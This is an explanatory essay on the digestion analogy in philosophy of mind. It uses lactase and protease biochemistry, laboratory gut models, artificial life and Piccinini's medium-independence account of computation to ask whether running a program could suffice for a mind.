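# The digestion analogy in philosophy of mind: processes that depend on what carries them out

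## What digestion does and what the analogy claims

The digestion analogy is an argument in the philosophy of mind about whether running the right computer program could be enough to give something a mind. A computer model of digestion does not break down any food. Some philosophers think the same is true of minds, so that a computer model of thinking would describe thought without producing any. The philosopher John Searle, who made the best-known version of the argument starting in 1980, held that the mind is a biological process like digestion. David Chalmers, a philosopher who has argued the other side since the 1990s, accepts the point about digestion but denies that it applies to minds.

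"Digestion" includes many processes, from chewing to the release of bile. The splitting of milk sugar is a single reaction, so it is easier to reason about, and it is enough for the argument.

### How lactase splits lactose

Lactose is the main sugar in milk. It consists of two smaller sugars, glucose and galactose, with a chemical bond between them. The gut cannot take it up in that form. The intestine absorbs carbohydrates only as single sugars, as *Congenital Lactase Deficiency*, a review of an inherited enzyme disorder, explains, and transporter proteins then carry those sugars into the cells of the gut wall. Something therefore has to cut the bond first. In humans this falls to lactase, an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction) on the surface of the cells that line the small intestine. The reaction uses up one molecule of water for each molecule of lactose:

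C₁₂H₂₂O₁₁ + H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + C₆H₁₂O₆

Glucose and galactose have the same formula and differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space. About 342 g of lactose and 18 g of water yield 180 g of each sugar, which the gut can absorb. A full-term infant can typically digest 60 to 70 g of lactose a day, according to *Lactose intolerance and gastrointestinal cow's milk allergy in infants and children*, so digesting 342 g would take five or six days.

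Water alone splits lactose too slowly to be useful, so the lactose in a carton of milk stays whole even though milk is mostly water. Lactase adds a pocket with the right shape and chemistry for the reaction. The human enzyme has two such pockets, called active sites, and *Genetics of Lactose Intolerance* identifies the working part of each as a glutamate, one of the amino acids that make up proteins. The glutamate acts as a nucleophile, meaning it has electrons to spare and bonds with an atom that is short of them. In enzymes of this type, that atom is the carbon on the galactose side of the bond between galactose and glucose. When the glutamate attaches to this carbon, glucose comes away. Galactose stays fixed to the enzyme briefly, until a water molecule takes the glutamate's place and releases it, leaving the enzyme ready for the next lactose. The reaction happens only if the pocket holds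 the sugar so that the right carbon lies against the glutamate.

The neighbouring enzymes show how much the fit matters. Chemists distinguish alpha bonds from beta bonds by the direction in which the bond leaves the sugar ring, and the bond in lactose is a beta bond. Lactase cuts beta bonds, while the two enzymes that deal with the sugars from starch and with table sugar cut alpha bonds, as *The Diverse Forms of Lactose Intolerance* sets out. Now take maltose, a sugar that the body gets from starch. It has exactly the formula of lactose, C₁₂H₂₂O₁₁, and splitting it also uses up one molecule of water and also yields two sugars of the formula C₆H₁₂O₆. On paper the two reactions are the same line of algebra. In the gut they need different enzymes, and someone who makes very little lactase can digest maltose without trouble and still fall ill from a glass of milk. (The fit is not perfectly exclusive.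 Lactase also splits cellobiose, a fragment of plant cellulose, and a few other compounds with beta bonds.)

When lactase is missing, lactose passes undigested into the colon, where bacteria ferment it into acids and gas. This causes discomfort in most people, but it can be fatal for a newborn with the inherited form of the deficiency unless the baby's diet is free of lactose.

### A program that computes the same reaction

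A program for this reaction can be a single line that multiplies the mass of lactose by 360/342. A litre of cow's milk contains about 50 g of lactose, so for a litre the program correctly returns 52.6 g of sugars and 2.6 g of water used. The milk itself still contains 50 g of lactose, however many times the program runs.

A more detailed program would make better predictions but still produce no glucose. This would be true even if it simulated every atom of the enzyme and the sugar, and could be used to work out why lactase breaks down lactose but not maltose.

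While the computer runs, currents flow, transistors switch and the casing warms up. These processes are as physical as anything in the gut, but none of them affects a beta bond. An engineer could connect the computer to a pump that adds lactase to the milk, but then the enzyme would split the lactose, not the computer. Philosophers call the program a *simulation* of digestion, a computation whose states someone can read as the states of another process. They call what happens in the gut an *instantiation*, a real case of the process.

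### The vocabulary of the dispute

Applying the argument about milk digestion to minds requires a few more terms. The *causal role* of a state or process is what causes it and what it causes. Pain, for example, typically results from damage to the body and leads to groaning, complaint and avoidance. A *vehicle* is the concrete physical item or state that carries a process, such as a lactase molecule in the gut or a voltage in a computer. Its *vehicle properties* are its physical and chemical properties, such as shape, charge, mass and reactivity. For lactase, these include the glutamate's tendency to bond with that one carbon atom.

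A kind of thing is *multiply realisable* if different sorts of mechanism can bring it about. Mousetraps are a stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* takes from the philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor. A sprung bar and a tray of glue both catch mice, but a mousetrap can't be made from just any material. As Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, evidence that several mechanisms will do is not by itself evidence that any material will.

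*Functionalism* is the view that causal roles define mental states. On this view, whatever plays the role of pain is pain, whether it is a state of a human brain or a "pod state" in a Martian, an example from Eric Schwitzgebel's essay *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*. *Computational functionalism* makes the stronger claim that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mental state, whatever the material. It implies that if a program captured the computation carried out by a brain in pain, anything running that program would be in pain too.

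Bishop and Nasuto (2026), who criticize the stronger view, trace it in *From Maps to Metabolism* to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in the 1960s. Putnam observed that the same Turing machine (the standard mathematical definition of a computing device) can run on different hardware. He also held that the same psychological state can occur in quite different organisms. He thought the best explanation of both facts was that the psychological state just is the kind of state that a Turing machine specifies. This is an inference to the best explanation, so someone can accept both observations and look for another explanation.

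Many people confuse the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role with the view that computation is enough to produce it, and the digestion analogy makes little sense unless the two are kept separate. Schwitzgebel compares pain with poison. A substance that has no tendency to sicken anybody is not a poison, however well a model of it behaves. A functionalist can treat pain the same way and require a tendency towards actual screaming and actual avoidance. This functionalist defines pain by its causal role but denies that computation is enough for it, because computation, on the usual account, is medium-independent, meaning that it depends only on differences among states and not on what the states are physically like.

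### The argument in three steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A simulation of digestion does not digest.
2. Mental processes resemble digestion in that their causal roles depend on vehicle properties.
3. So running a program is not enough for a mental process.

Step (1) is a clear case in which running a program is not enough. Step (2) is an explanation of that case, extended to minds. Part of lactase's role is to cut a particular bond, which only something with the right shape and reactivity can do. If the role of a pain or a thought is like that, then part of what it does in the brain requires specific properties of cells or molecules. A machine whose parts lack those properties could run a program that matches the brain state for state and still not fill the role. It would then have no pain, just as a computer simulating digestion has no glucose.

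Because of the word "enough", (3) allows that a computer might have a mind. If one did, the program would not be the whole reason, and something about the physical machine would also have to contribute.

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts (1), including the people who reject (3). In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) defends the claim that the right computation suffices for a mind, but he also gives one of the plainest statements of (1). He suggests that if the parts of a digestive system were replaced with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, the process would after a while no longer be digestion, because the system would break down no food and extract no energy. On his account, digestion, hurricanes and tubes of toothpaste all require a particular physical and chemical makeup, but minds do not.

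A more recent defence of a computational view, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), also concedes that a simulated brain is not a biological brain and that simulated water does not wet the computer. It says these things are true "at the base-substrate level", meaning the level of the physical machine running the simulation, but denies that they settle anything about consciousness. On its account, an ordinary digital simulation may well lack consciousness if consciousness depends on biological chemistry as such, but the difference in material is irrelevant if consciousness depends on a certain causal and computational organisation.

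One reason that (1) settles so little is that, unlike with digestion, simulating some things produces real instances of them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who is sceptical of computational functionalism, told Nautilus that an algorithm that plays chess really is playing chess. Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, add a simulated desk calculator, which does real sums, and digital money, which is real money. They contrast these with a simulated hurricane and a simulated tikka masala, which are not real ones. In their view, the two groups differ in the level of detail that makes a thing what it is. A model of a hurricane keeps the mathematical relations but leaves out the water and wind that make it a hurricane. A model of a calculator also leaves out the original material, but it keeps the logical relations, which are all that adding requires.

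So (1) shows that simulating some processes on a computer does not carry them out, and chess shows that simulating others does. Neither fact settles which kind of process the mind is. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the argument from simulation "simply assumes an answer" to the question of what consciousness depends on. Someone who wants to establish (3) has to argue for (2) with reasons based on minds rather than digestion, and a computational functionalist has to argue against (2).

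### Not every material, or only living tissue

If someone did establish (2) and (3), how much would follow about what minds can be made of? There are two quite different answers with similar names.

The weak conclusion, that not every material will do, follows almost directly from (3). The same program can run on silicon chips or, very slowly, on water pipes and valves, because it requires only a material with enough distinguishable states. If running the program is not enough, the material must also make a difference. The weak conclusion does not identify which materials would work, and there could be many. Bishop and Nasuto draw only this weak conclusion. They hold that consciousness depends on self-organising physical processes based on metabolism, the chemical turnover by which an organism maintains itself, and that computation cannot replace these processes. They still leave open the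 possibility of artificial consciousness.

The strong conclusion is that only living tissue can support a mind. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, calls a position of this kind "organicism". It holds that even a robot whose artificial brain ran the same algorithms along the same pathways as a human brain would have no mind, because it would not use the same biological processes. He adds that few people hold this view today. His main example is Block, whom he distinguishes from the philosopher Rosa Cao. On his reading, Block thinks that biology contributes something to the mind beyond any function it performs, while Cao thinks that biology matters because it performs functions that nothing else can. Cao's view is closer to the lactase case, where the enzyme's chemistry matters because it lets the enzyme cut lactose.

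Seth's biological naturalism also belongs near this end. Its core claim is that only living systems are conscious, though the commentary *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that he allows for conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". This leaves some room for conscious systems made of unfamiliar materials, as long as they are alive.

Steps (1) to (3) contain no premise about life. To reach the strong conclusion, we must add that only living things have the vehicle properties that mental roles require. That is a further claim about biology and chemistry, and it needs its own evidence. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a reply to Seth, Johannes Kleiner, a mathematician who works on consciousness, argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If he is right, showing that minds need those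 properties would support the weak conclusion but would not prove the strong one.

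## How many ways there are to digest

A process can depend on the physical properties of the things that carry it out, even if many different things can carry it out. Digestion is one such process. Organisms digest in different places and with enzymes that evolved separately, but they all have to break the same few kinds of chemical bond, and only a limited range of molecules can do that.

### Inside cells, in guts and outside the body

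An amoeba has no gut. It flows around a bacterium and encloses it in a bubble of membrane. Small sacs called lysosomes then merge with the bubble and empty enzymes into it. The inside of the bubble becomes acidic, the enzymes break down the bacterium, and the useful pieces pass through the membrane into the rest of the cell. Sponges feed this way too, with individual cells engulfing and digesting food.

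A gut lets an animal eat things bigger than its own cells. The human stomach supplies acid and the enzyme pepsin. The pancreas then releases trypsin and several other enzymes into the small intestine, where cells in the wall absorb the products of digestion.

Most spiders can take in only liquids, so they digest before they swallow. A spider brings up fluid from its gut onto its prey, waits, and sucks up the result. A fungus growing through a log digests without swallowing. It releases enzymes into the wood and absorbs the sugars that drift back, though nearby bacteria absorb some too.

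Carnivorous plants digest prey with their leaves. The Venus flytrap seals its trap around an insect and fills it with acid and enzymes, and Asian pitcher plants keep a pool of fluid that contains relatives of pepsin. These plants make their own sugar from sunlight, so they get mostly nitrogen and phosphorus from the insects. The South African shrub *Roridula* catches insects on sticky leaves, but a bug that lives on the plant eats the catch, and the plant takes up nitrogen from the bug's droppings.

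### Different enzymes, the same bond

All of these organisms need to break down protein. Peptide bonds link one amino acid to the next in a protein. In plain water at room temperature, a peptide bond typically lasts for centuries. It breaks faster only if something attacks a particular carbon atom in the bond.

Trypsin does this with three amino acids: a serine, a histidine and an aspartate. The histidine pulls a hydrogen off the serine, and the serine's bare oxygen then attacks the carbon. One part of the protein comes away, while the other stays attached to the serine until a water molecule releases it, much as galactose stays attached to lactase briefly.

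Subtilisin, an enzyme that soil bacteria release to feed on protein around them, uses the same three amino acids as trypsin, in almost the same positions. But its chain folds into a different shape, and the three amino acids come in a different order along it: histidine, aspartate, serine in trypsin, but aspartate, histidine, serine in subtilisin. Biologists conclude from these differences that the arrangement evolved twice.

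Unlike trypsin, pepsin never becomes attached to the protein, because its two aspartates hold a water molecule and make it attack the carbon directly. This difference also explains why the two human enzymes work in different places. Pepsin needs one of its aspartates to carry a hydrogen and the other not to, which is what happens in acid. Trypsin needs its histidine free to accept a hydrogen, but in strong acid the histidine already has one.

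There are a few more methods. Some enzymes, including many in spiders' digestive fluid, use a zinc ion to prepare the water, and the flytrap relies largely on enzymes that attack with a sulphur atom. But although protein-cutting enzymes have been evolving for billions of years, biochemists sort nearly all of the thousands they know into about half a dozen such mechanisms.

### A stomach, a laboratory gut and a numerical model

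Food scientists often want to know what happens to a food in the gut without feeding it to anyone. Many of them use INFOGEST, a standard laboratory procedure that takes its name from the international research network behind it. *A Simple Validated Method for the Estimation of Pepsin Activity* describes it as a "harmonized static method". Static means that each stage has fixed conditions. In a study of an oat drink, *Survival of Lacticaseibacillus rhamnosus LRB in a Potential Synbiotic Oat Beverage*, the researchers started with 5 mL of the drink and went through these stages, at 37 °C and with constant shaking:

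| Stage | Fluid added | Active ingredients | pH | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 5 mL | amylase, 75 units per mL | 7 | 2 minutes |
| Stomach | 10 mL | pepsin, 2,000 units per mL | 3 | 2 hours |
| Small intestine | 20 mL | pancreatin, 100 units per mL; bile salts, 10 mM | 7 | 2 hours |

Amylase splits starch, and pancreatin is a mixture of enzymes from the pancreas, including trypsin. The pepsin usually comes from pigs, according to *Application of In Vitro Digestion Models in the Evaluation of Dietary Supplements*. TIM-1, a more elaborate machine developed by the Dutch research institute TNO, has separate compartments for the stomach and the parts of the small intestine. Flexible walls squeeze the food along, and membranes draw off the products. A computer controls the flow of acid and enzymes, but the enzymes do the digesting, as with the lactase pump.

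A numerical model leaves out the enzymes and keeps only the quantities. The simplest version assumes that the pepsin always breaks down the same fraction of the remaining protein per minute:

P(t) = P₀ e^(−kt)

Here P₀ is the protein at the start, P(t) is what remains after t minutes, and k is the rate. If the stomach digests half the protein every 30 minutes, k is about 0.023 per minute. After two hours, a sixteenth remains, so 8 g of protein becomes 0.5 g. If the rate is right, a technician who weighs the protein in a flask after two hours will also find 0.5 g.

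The stomach and the flask break down food, but the model doesn't, because no pepsin, acid or water touches any protein while it runs. The same figures can be attached to all three, including the 2,000 units of pepsin activity. In the model, someone would have typed that number in. Laboratories measure pepsin's activity, as *A Simple Validated Method* explains, by mixing it with haemoglobin, the protein of red blood cells, and then measuring how much ultraviolet light the leftover liquid absorbs.

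The difference also shows in how researchers stop a laboratory digestion. *Microbial inulinase promotes fructan hydrolysis under simulated gastric conditions* reports heating the mixture to 90 °C for ten minutes. *Impact of alfalfa (Medicago sativa L.) galactomannan*, a study of milk proteins, describes diluting the mixture tenfold and adding chemicals that block protein-cutting enzymes. *Maillard reaction products in plant-based dairy alternatives and their release* describes adding a strong acid. All of these methods disable the enzyme molecules. A modeller can represent any of them by setting k to zero, without changing the computer's temperature.

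The food scientists call what happens in the flask "simulated digestion". The term is confusing here because a simulation in the philosophers' sense is a computation, and nothing in the flask is being computed. The protein is really split, although the flask stands in for a stomach in that no cells release the acid and no gut wall absorbs the products.

### What makes digestion one kind of thing

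Whether the flask is digesting depends on what unites the amoeba, the spider and the flytrap. Philosophers call a group a *natural kind* if its members belong together in nature and not just in our habits of sorting, so that studying some of them teaches us about the rest. Gold is a standard example, while jade is a standard example of a group that doesn't qualify, because the name covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaegwon Kim argued that a mental kind with very different physical realisers would fail to be a natural kind for the same reason. The same might be true of digestion.

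One way to define digestion is by its effect, the breaking of food into pieces small enough to absorb. By this definition the flask digests, but so does washing powder, which often contains subtilisin, an enzyme that breaks up egg on a shirt. So does a chemist who heats meat in strong hydrochloric acid for a day, with no enzyme present, until only amino acids remain. Chemists do say that they "digest" samples, so the definition isn't absurd, but it covers much more than what biologists study as digestion.

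Defining digestion by its mechanism, as the splitting of food by enzymes with the help of water, excludes breakdown by hot acid but still includes enzymes working in a flask or in washing powder. It also raises the question of how finely to describe the mechanism. If the details of the attack on the carbon matter, an egg goes through one kind of process in the stomach and another in the intestine a few hours later, and "digestion" covers different kinds of process, much as "jade" covers two different minerals.

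We could instead define digestion by its role in an organism's nutrition, as any process that breaks food down into a form the organism can absorb. I think most biologists would recognise this definition.

This account covers the amoeba, the spider, the fungus and the flytrap, and it excludes the laundry. It also covers a person whose damaged gut wall absorbs little, because the stomach's function is still to break down food for absorption. On this account, *Roridula* feeds on the products of an insect's digestion and does none of its own, which seems right. The flask carries out the chemical part of digestion but doesn't count as a case of digestion, because nobody absorbs the oat drink and the technicians only take samples of it for analysis.

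The nutritional account fits the biology best, though it implies, a little strangely, that pepsin doesn't digest protein in a flask, where it does exactly what it does in a pig. The numerical model doesn't digest on any of the three accounts, because it has no effect on food, contains no enzymes and feeds no organism. Even the nutritional account, the most abstract of the three, includes the breakdown of actual food.

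### When two realisers really differ

There may also be fewer ways to digest than there seem to be. Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger, who doubt that minds are as multiply realisable as functionalists have assumed, argue that two things are different realisations of a kind only if they differ in the properties that let them do what defines the kind. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives Shapiro's example of two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. Both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork in the same way, so the corkscrews count as only one realisation.

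Pig pepsin and human pepsin are like the two corkscrews. Their chains of amino acids differ in many places, but the same two aspartates do the cutting. More surprisingly, trypsin and subtilisin attack the bond with nearly identical parts, even though they have different ancestors and different folds. They are therefore a weaker case of multiple realisation than those differences suggest. Polger makes a similar point about minds. Many different creatures may share a mental state because of some physical property they have in common.

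Trypsin and pepsin do pass the test, because they cut protein in different ways. Trypsin uses a serine that bonds with the protein, while pepsin uses a pair of aspartates that direct a water molecule at it. Shapiro has a second objection that applies to such cases. He argues that if two realisers have little in common that matters to their job, there will be little to say about both of them, and any law that covers them will be "numbingly dull". Examples of such laws are that all mousetraps catch mice and that all protein-cutting enzymes cut protein.

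An enzyme that cuts protein can also cut up the cell that makes it. The stomach therefore makes pepsin in an inactive form, with an extra stretch of chain that has to come off before the enzyme works. The pancreas does the same with trypsin, and bacteria do it with subtilisin. This is an informative generalisation across different mechanisms. It holds because the enzymes act on the same material that cells contain. It doesn't cover a program that models protein-cutting, because the program poses no such danger to the computer running it.

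The number of ways to digest also depends on how closely we compare them. Trypsin cuts next to the amino acids lysine and arginine, while pepsin mostly cuts next to bulky, water-repelling ones. Mark Couch, another philosopher discussed in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, points out that octopus eyes and primate eyes differ in the light they respond to as well as in their parts, so they may not have quite the same function. By that standard, trypsin and pepsin have different functions, each with one realisation. They share a function only if we describe it more loosely, as cutting protein into small pieces. That description allows more realisers, but only ones that act on protein.

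### Simulated organisms that eat

Researchers in artificial life, who build programs and robots that behave like organisms, have had a similar dispute about life as a whole. Christopher Langton, one of the field's founders, held that life is a property of how matter is organised, not of the matter itself. He hoped to create it in a "virtual medium". The claim that creatures that exist only in a computer could be alive became known as strong artificial life. Tom Ray, a botanist, made this claim about his program Tierra, in which strings of computer code copy themselves, compete for memory and evolve.

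In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden 1998), the case against metabolism in computer programs depends on how metabolism is defined. If it requires only energy, Ray's creatures have it, because they vanish when the computer loses power. Under a stricter definition, each creature must have its own supply of energy and use it up by acting. Grey Walter's robot "tortoises", built around 1950, met this definition because they ran on batteries and went back to recharge them. A simulated animal with an energy score doesn't meet it, because the score isn't energy. Biologists usually use an even stricter definition, in which an organism uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body. This rules out the tortoises as well as every program.

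Margaret Boden's main example is *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game about small furry animals called norns. Each norn has a simulated chemistry with 255 "chemicals", and the program models its glucose metabolism, reaction to toxins and antibody production. Boden says that there is no actual glucose and so no metabolism. She adds that words like "eat", "food" and "hungry" strictly belong in inverted commas when applied to norns, but that "learn" does not, because the norns really do change their behaviour because of what has happened to them.

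Boden thinks life requires real chemistry, but not necessarily ours. She allows that an artificial system with an exotic biochemistry, perhaps not even based on carbon, could be alive if it maintained its own body. She also accepts that real chemistry isn't sufficient, since a metabolic network working in a test tube would probably not count as life. This is close to the verdict on the laboratory gut.

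Someone could reply that "life" is a flexible word and that we could drop metabolism from the list of requirements. Boden says the only motive for doing so would be a prior belief that life is abstract, which is the point in dispute. That is fair, but a defender of strong artificial life could object that she also relies on a prior belief, about what biologists already mean by the word. The argument that the word is flexible is weaker against digestion, because even if we agreed to call norns alive, their meals would contain no glucose.

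In *Learning from functionalism* (2010), a reprint of a paper from the early 1990s, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober observes that biologists often run models on a computer because the mathematics is too hard to solve directly. He accepts this use of computers as an aid to thought, like pencil and paper. An engineer can use a computer to calculate what will happen to a bridge under stress, "but the computer is not itself a bridge". Sober's point is narrower than Boden's. He argues that however well a model of life works, its success gives us no reason to call the computer alive. That conclusion needs a further argument, and *Life, “Artificial Life,” and Scientific Explanation* records that Sober challenged the existing ones.

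### From many materials to a program

As with mousetraps, a job that several materials can do may still be beyond most others. Langton's mistake is to infer from the plausible claim that life could exist in many materials that the material doesn't matter, and therefore that the organisation must be enough. Pepsin and trypsin show that cutting proteins doesn't require a serine, but it still requires something that can attack a carbon atom.

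Harnad (1994) made the same distinction in *Artificial Life*. He argued that synthetic organisms could be made of radically different stuff from natural ones and still be really alive, provided that they had the right causal interactions with the world. Virtual organisms, he argued, could not be alive, because they are only symbols that we can interpret as if they were alive. *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life* asks where a virtual organism is supposed to be and what it is made of. Similarly, a virtual meal, if it is anywhere, is in the computer's memory as a pattern of electric charges, and running the program doesn't turn those charges into amino acids.

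Temperature is perhaps the clearest example, since nobody thinks of it as especially biological. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that temperature is one thing in a gas, another in a solid and another in a plasma, and that even a vacuum can have one. Few properties have more varied realisers, but a program that models a heatwave doesn't warm the room beyond the heat the computer would give off anyway.

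Suppose humans, octopuses and some future silicon robot all turned out to feel pain. That would refute the idea that pain requires human neurons, but it would not show that running a program is enough for pain. The three might share some physical property that pain depends on, just as trypsin and subtilisin share one that digestion depends on.

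## Why digestion is not computation

A program that models digestion does not break down food, but a program that models an adding machine does add. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's account of computation explains the difference. He holds that any material with enough distinguishable states can carry out a given computation, provided that its parts work together in the right way. Any such material can carry out adding, but this is not true of digestion.

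### What makes a process a computation

Piccinini started with a narrower account in *Computing Mechanisms* (2007), where he held that a computing mechanism has the function of producing strings of symbols from other strings according to a general rule, as when a machine adds 101 and 11 in binary and returns 1000. This fits digital computers but not analog ones, which work with smoothly varying quantities such as the angle of a shaft. He later wanted a definition that covered both, along with any computing that brains do, and he explains in *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence* that he found one in the idea of medium independence. He took the idea from Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology who had used the term in 2003 for patterns of electrical pulses in nerves. John Haugeland, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, had used it in 1985 for formal systems such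 as chess.

Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) gives the broader definition, in which a physical computing system is a mechanism that has computing as one of its functions. A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities together produce some result. A function is what something is for, so pumping blood is a function of the heart but making a thumping noise is not, although the heart does both. Computing means processing vehicles according to a rule, which is any mapping from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs. The system doesn't have to contain a copy of the rule.

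This still covers many things, so a further condition has to narrow it. The rule must be "sensitive only to differences between portions" of the vehicles along certain dimensions, a phrase that Maley (2023), one of Piccinini's critics, quotes in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*. The vehicles' other physical properties must make no difference. A pocket calculator's circuits, for example, respond to whether a voltage is high or low. They would give the same answers if the wires were gold instead of copper, or a few degrees warmer.

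Philosophers in this debate use *degrees of freedom* to mean the dimensions along which something can vary. In *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, Coelho Mollo gives the example of a robot that has two because it can move only forwards, backwards, left and right. He says that to compute digitally, a system needs two classes of state that it can settle into and that its rules can treat differently. These could be high and low voltages, or the presence and absence of beer tins.

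Digestion meets most of this definition. The gut is a mechanism with a function, and lactase follows a rule, turning one molecule of lactose and one of water into one of glucose and one of galactose. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, lists digestion with planetary systems among the things that Piccinini's account excludes because they have no function. That can't be the right reason to exclude digestion, since the stomach is for digesting as clearly as the heart is for pumping.

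Digestion is not computation because its definition depends on particular substances. A computation is defined only by differences among states, whereas other processes are defined in terms of what Piccinini calls "specific physical alterations of specific substances". *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) applies this phrase to digestion. The rule for lactase, for example, specifies two particular sugars and the bond between them, and a description that left them out would no longer describe digestion. Rescorla's review of Piccinini's book, *Physical Computation*, reports the same verdict on digestion, though Rescorla doubts that mental processes are medium-independent either.

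### One realiser, many realisers, any medium

Kinds of thing differ in how much they demand of whatever realises them. At one extreme is a kind with a single realiser. Coelho Mollo borrows an example from Lawrence Shapiro, the class of things that can scratch sapphires, and says that only diamonds are hard enough. (Silicon carbide, a common abrasive, can do it too, so the example isn't quite right, but the idea is clear.)

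Many processes can be carried out by different mechanisms (their realisers) but always act on the same sort of thing (their medium). Bicycles, ferries and lifts transport people in different ways, but each has to move a person. Digestion is one of these processes, because pepsin and trypsin work differently but both need protein to cut.

A medium-independent kind doesn't specify the physical form of its inputs and outputs. Fuentes takes from Piccinini the example of a device that raises one number to the power of another. Given 2 and 3, it must return 8, but the numbers can be voltages, notches on a wheel or heaps of stones. Piccinini's chapter *Mechanisms, Multiple Realizability, and Medium Independence* states that the inputs and outputs that define such a kind must be multiply realisable, as must the mechanism that connects them.

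Medium-independent kinds are also multiply realisable. If voltages can represent numbers in one device and stones can represent them in another, the two devices need different mechanisms, because nothing that combines voltages also moves stones from heap to heap. Piccinini allows for a few strange exceptions, such as a medium-independent process as large as the universe, which would leave no material for a second version.

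Being multiply realisable does not make a process computational. Mousetraps are multiply realisable, but their input is always a free mouse and their output is always a caught one. A device that turned a high voltage into a low one would not be a mousetrap, even if someone labelled the voltages "free" and "caught".

Coelho Mollo treats the difference between multiple realisability and medium independence as one of degree, with sapphire scratchers at one end of a scale and computers at the other. On this view, digestion would be somewhere in the middle, and it might be unclear how far along the scale a process has to be to count as computing. The requirement about inputs and outputs gives a clearer answer, because a gut can digest many forms of food but can't digest a voltage.

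### Replacing the parts

One way to apply the definition is to replace everything in a process with something else that goes through matching changes of state, and ask whether the result is still the same process.

An AND gate is one of the basic components of a digital computer. It has two inputs and one output, each of which can be 0 or 1, and the output is 1 only if both inputs are. In an electronic version, anything near 0 volts counts as 0 and anything near 5 volts counts as 1. Two electrically operated switches sit one after the other on a wire from a 5-volt supply to the output, and each switch closes when its input is 1. Current reaches the output only if both switches are closed, and otherwise a resistor connected to ground keeps the output at 0 volts.

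The same gate can be built from water. A level below 10 cm counts as 0 and a level above 30 cm counts as 1. A pipe runs from a reservoir, kept filled to 40 cm, into an output tank with a small drain. The pipe has two valves in series, and each opens when a float rises in its own input tank. If both input tanks are full, water enters the output tank faster than the drain can empty it, and the level settles at around 36 cm. If either input tank is empty, its valve stays shut and the output tank drains.

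| Input A | Input B | Output | Voltages | Water levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 V and 0 V give 0 V | 0 cm and 0 cm give 0 cm |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 V and 5 V give 0 V | 0 cm and 36 cm give 0 cm |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 V and 0 V give 0 V | 36 cm and 0 cm give 0 cm |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 V and 5 V give 5 V | 36 cm and 36 cm give 36 cm |

Both devices are AND gates. The water gate is an AND gate in its own right, not a model of the electrical one. With enough tanks and the other basic gates, an engineer could build a machine that really adds.

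A lot changes with the material. The electrical gate responds in a few thousandths of a second, while the water gate might take a minute and can't ring an electric doorbell. But neither speed nor the ability to ring a doorbell is part of what makes something an AND gate. The test always depends on first deciding what defines the process.

Suppose a wooden machine stands in for the enzyme lactase, a red block pinned to a blue block stands in for lactose, and a peg stands in for the water molecule.

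| Lactase | Wooden machine |
|---|---|
| The empty pocket takes in a lactose. | The empty clamp takes in a pair of blocks. |
| The bond breaks and glucose leaves. | The pin comes out and the red block falls away. |
| Galactose stays attached to the enzyme. | The blue block stays in the clamp. |
| A water molecule releases the galactose. | A peg pushes the blue block out. |

The states match one for one, and the machine returns to its starting state, ready for the next pair. It produces a heap of coloured blocks, but no sugar for a baby to absorb.

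The enzyme is the flexible part of lactose digestion, because some replacements also split the sugar. The lactase in pharmacy tablets usually comes from a fungus, and hot acid would work too, though not in the gut. But if the enzyme stays the same and blocks replace the lactose, nothing happens.

The wooden machine does carry out a more general process, which we might call "splitting a pair and releasing the halves in turn". That process may well be medium-independent, but it isn't digestion. Fuentes makes a similar point about a music box, which turns bumps on a cylinder into a tune. If we keep only the mathematical pattern of the notes and leave out the sound, we no longer have a music box, because a music box is for producing sound.

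### Maley's objection: door locks that compute

Maley accepts that burning methane isn't a computation and that computing is in some sense medium-independent. But he argues that Piccinini's definition can be read in two ways and fails on both.

On the reading he calls Rules-First, we study a system, find out which properties its behaviour responds to, and conclude that it is medium-independent if its other properties make no difference. This seems the right way to approach a brain, but it also implies that an ordinary cylinder lock computes. The lock opens if the ridges of the key have the right heights in the right order, whatever the key's colour, temperature and, within limits, metal. Its rule is therefore sensitive only to differences in height, and since the lock has the function of applying that rule, it computes. Lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and the Watt governor, a spinning device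 that regulates the speed of a steam engine, also count as computing on this reading, though Piccinini wants to exclude things like these.

On the reading Maley calls MI-First, the rules must be defined as medium-independent from the start, like the rules of a Turing machine. This suits manufactured computers, because engineers build them to follow such rules. Brains have no rules defined for them in advance. We could stipulate that a brain follows a medium-independent rule, but the account was supposed to determine whether it does.

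Maley considers several ways to avoid counting locks and sprinklers as computers. Limiting computation to digits would exclude locks and sprinklers that vary smoothly, but also analog computers. He argues that it doesn't help to insist that locks aren't for computing, because the definition specifies what computing is, and by that definition the lock has the function of computing.

The requirement that inputs and outputs be multiply realisable gives Piccinini a better reply. A sprinkler's output has to be water, since a voltage could not water a lawn. A lock is a harder case because its input can vary, as in hotel locks that respond to a card instead of a metal key. But its output still has to hold a door shut. The lock also compares the pattern it receives with a stored one, and if that step is a small computation inside a device with another purpose, this may not be a serious problem for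 Piccinini.

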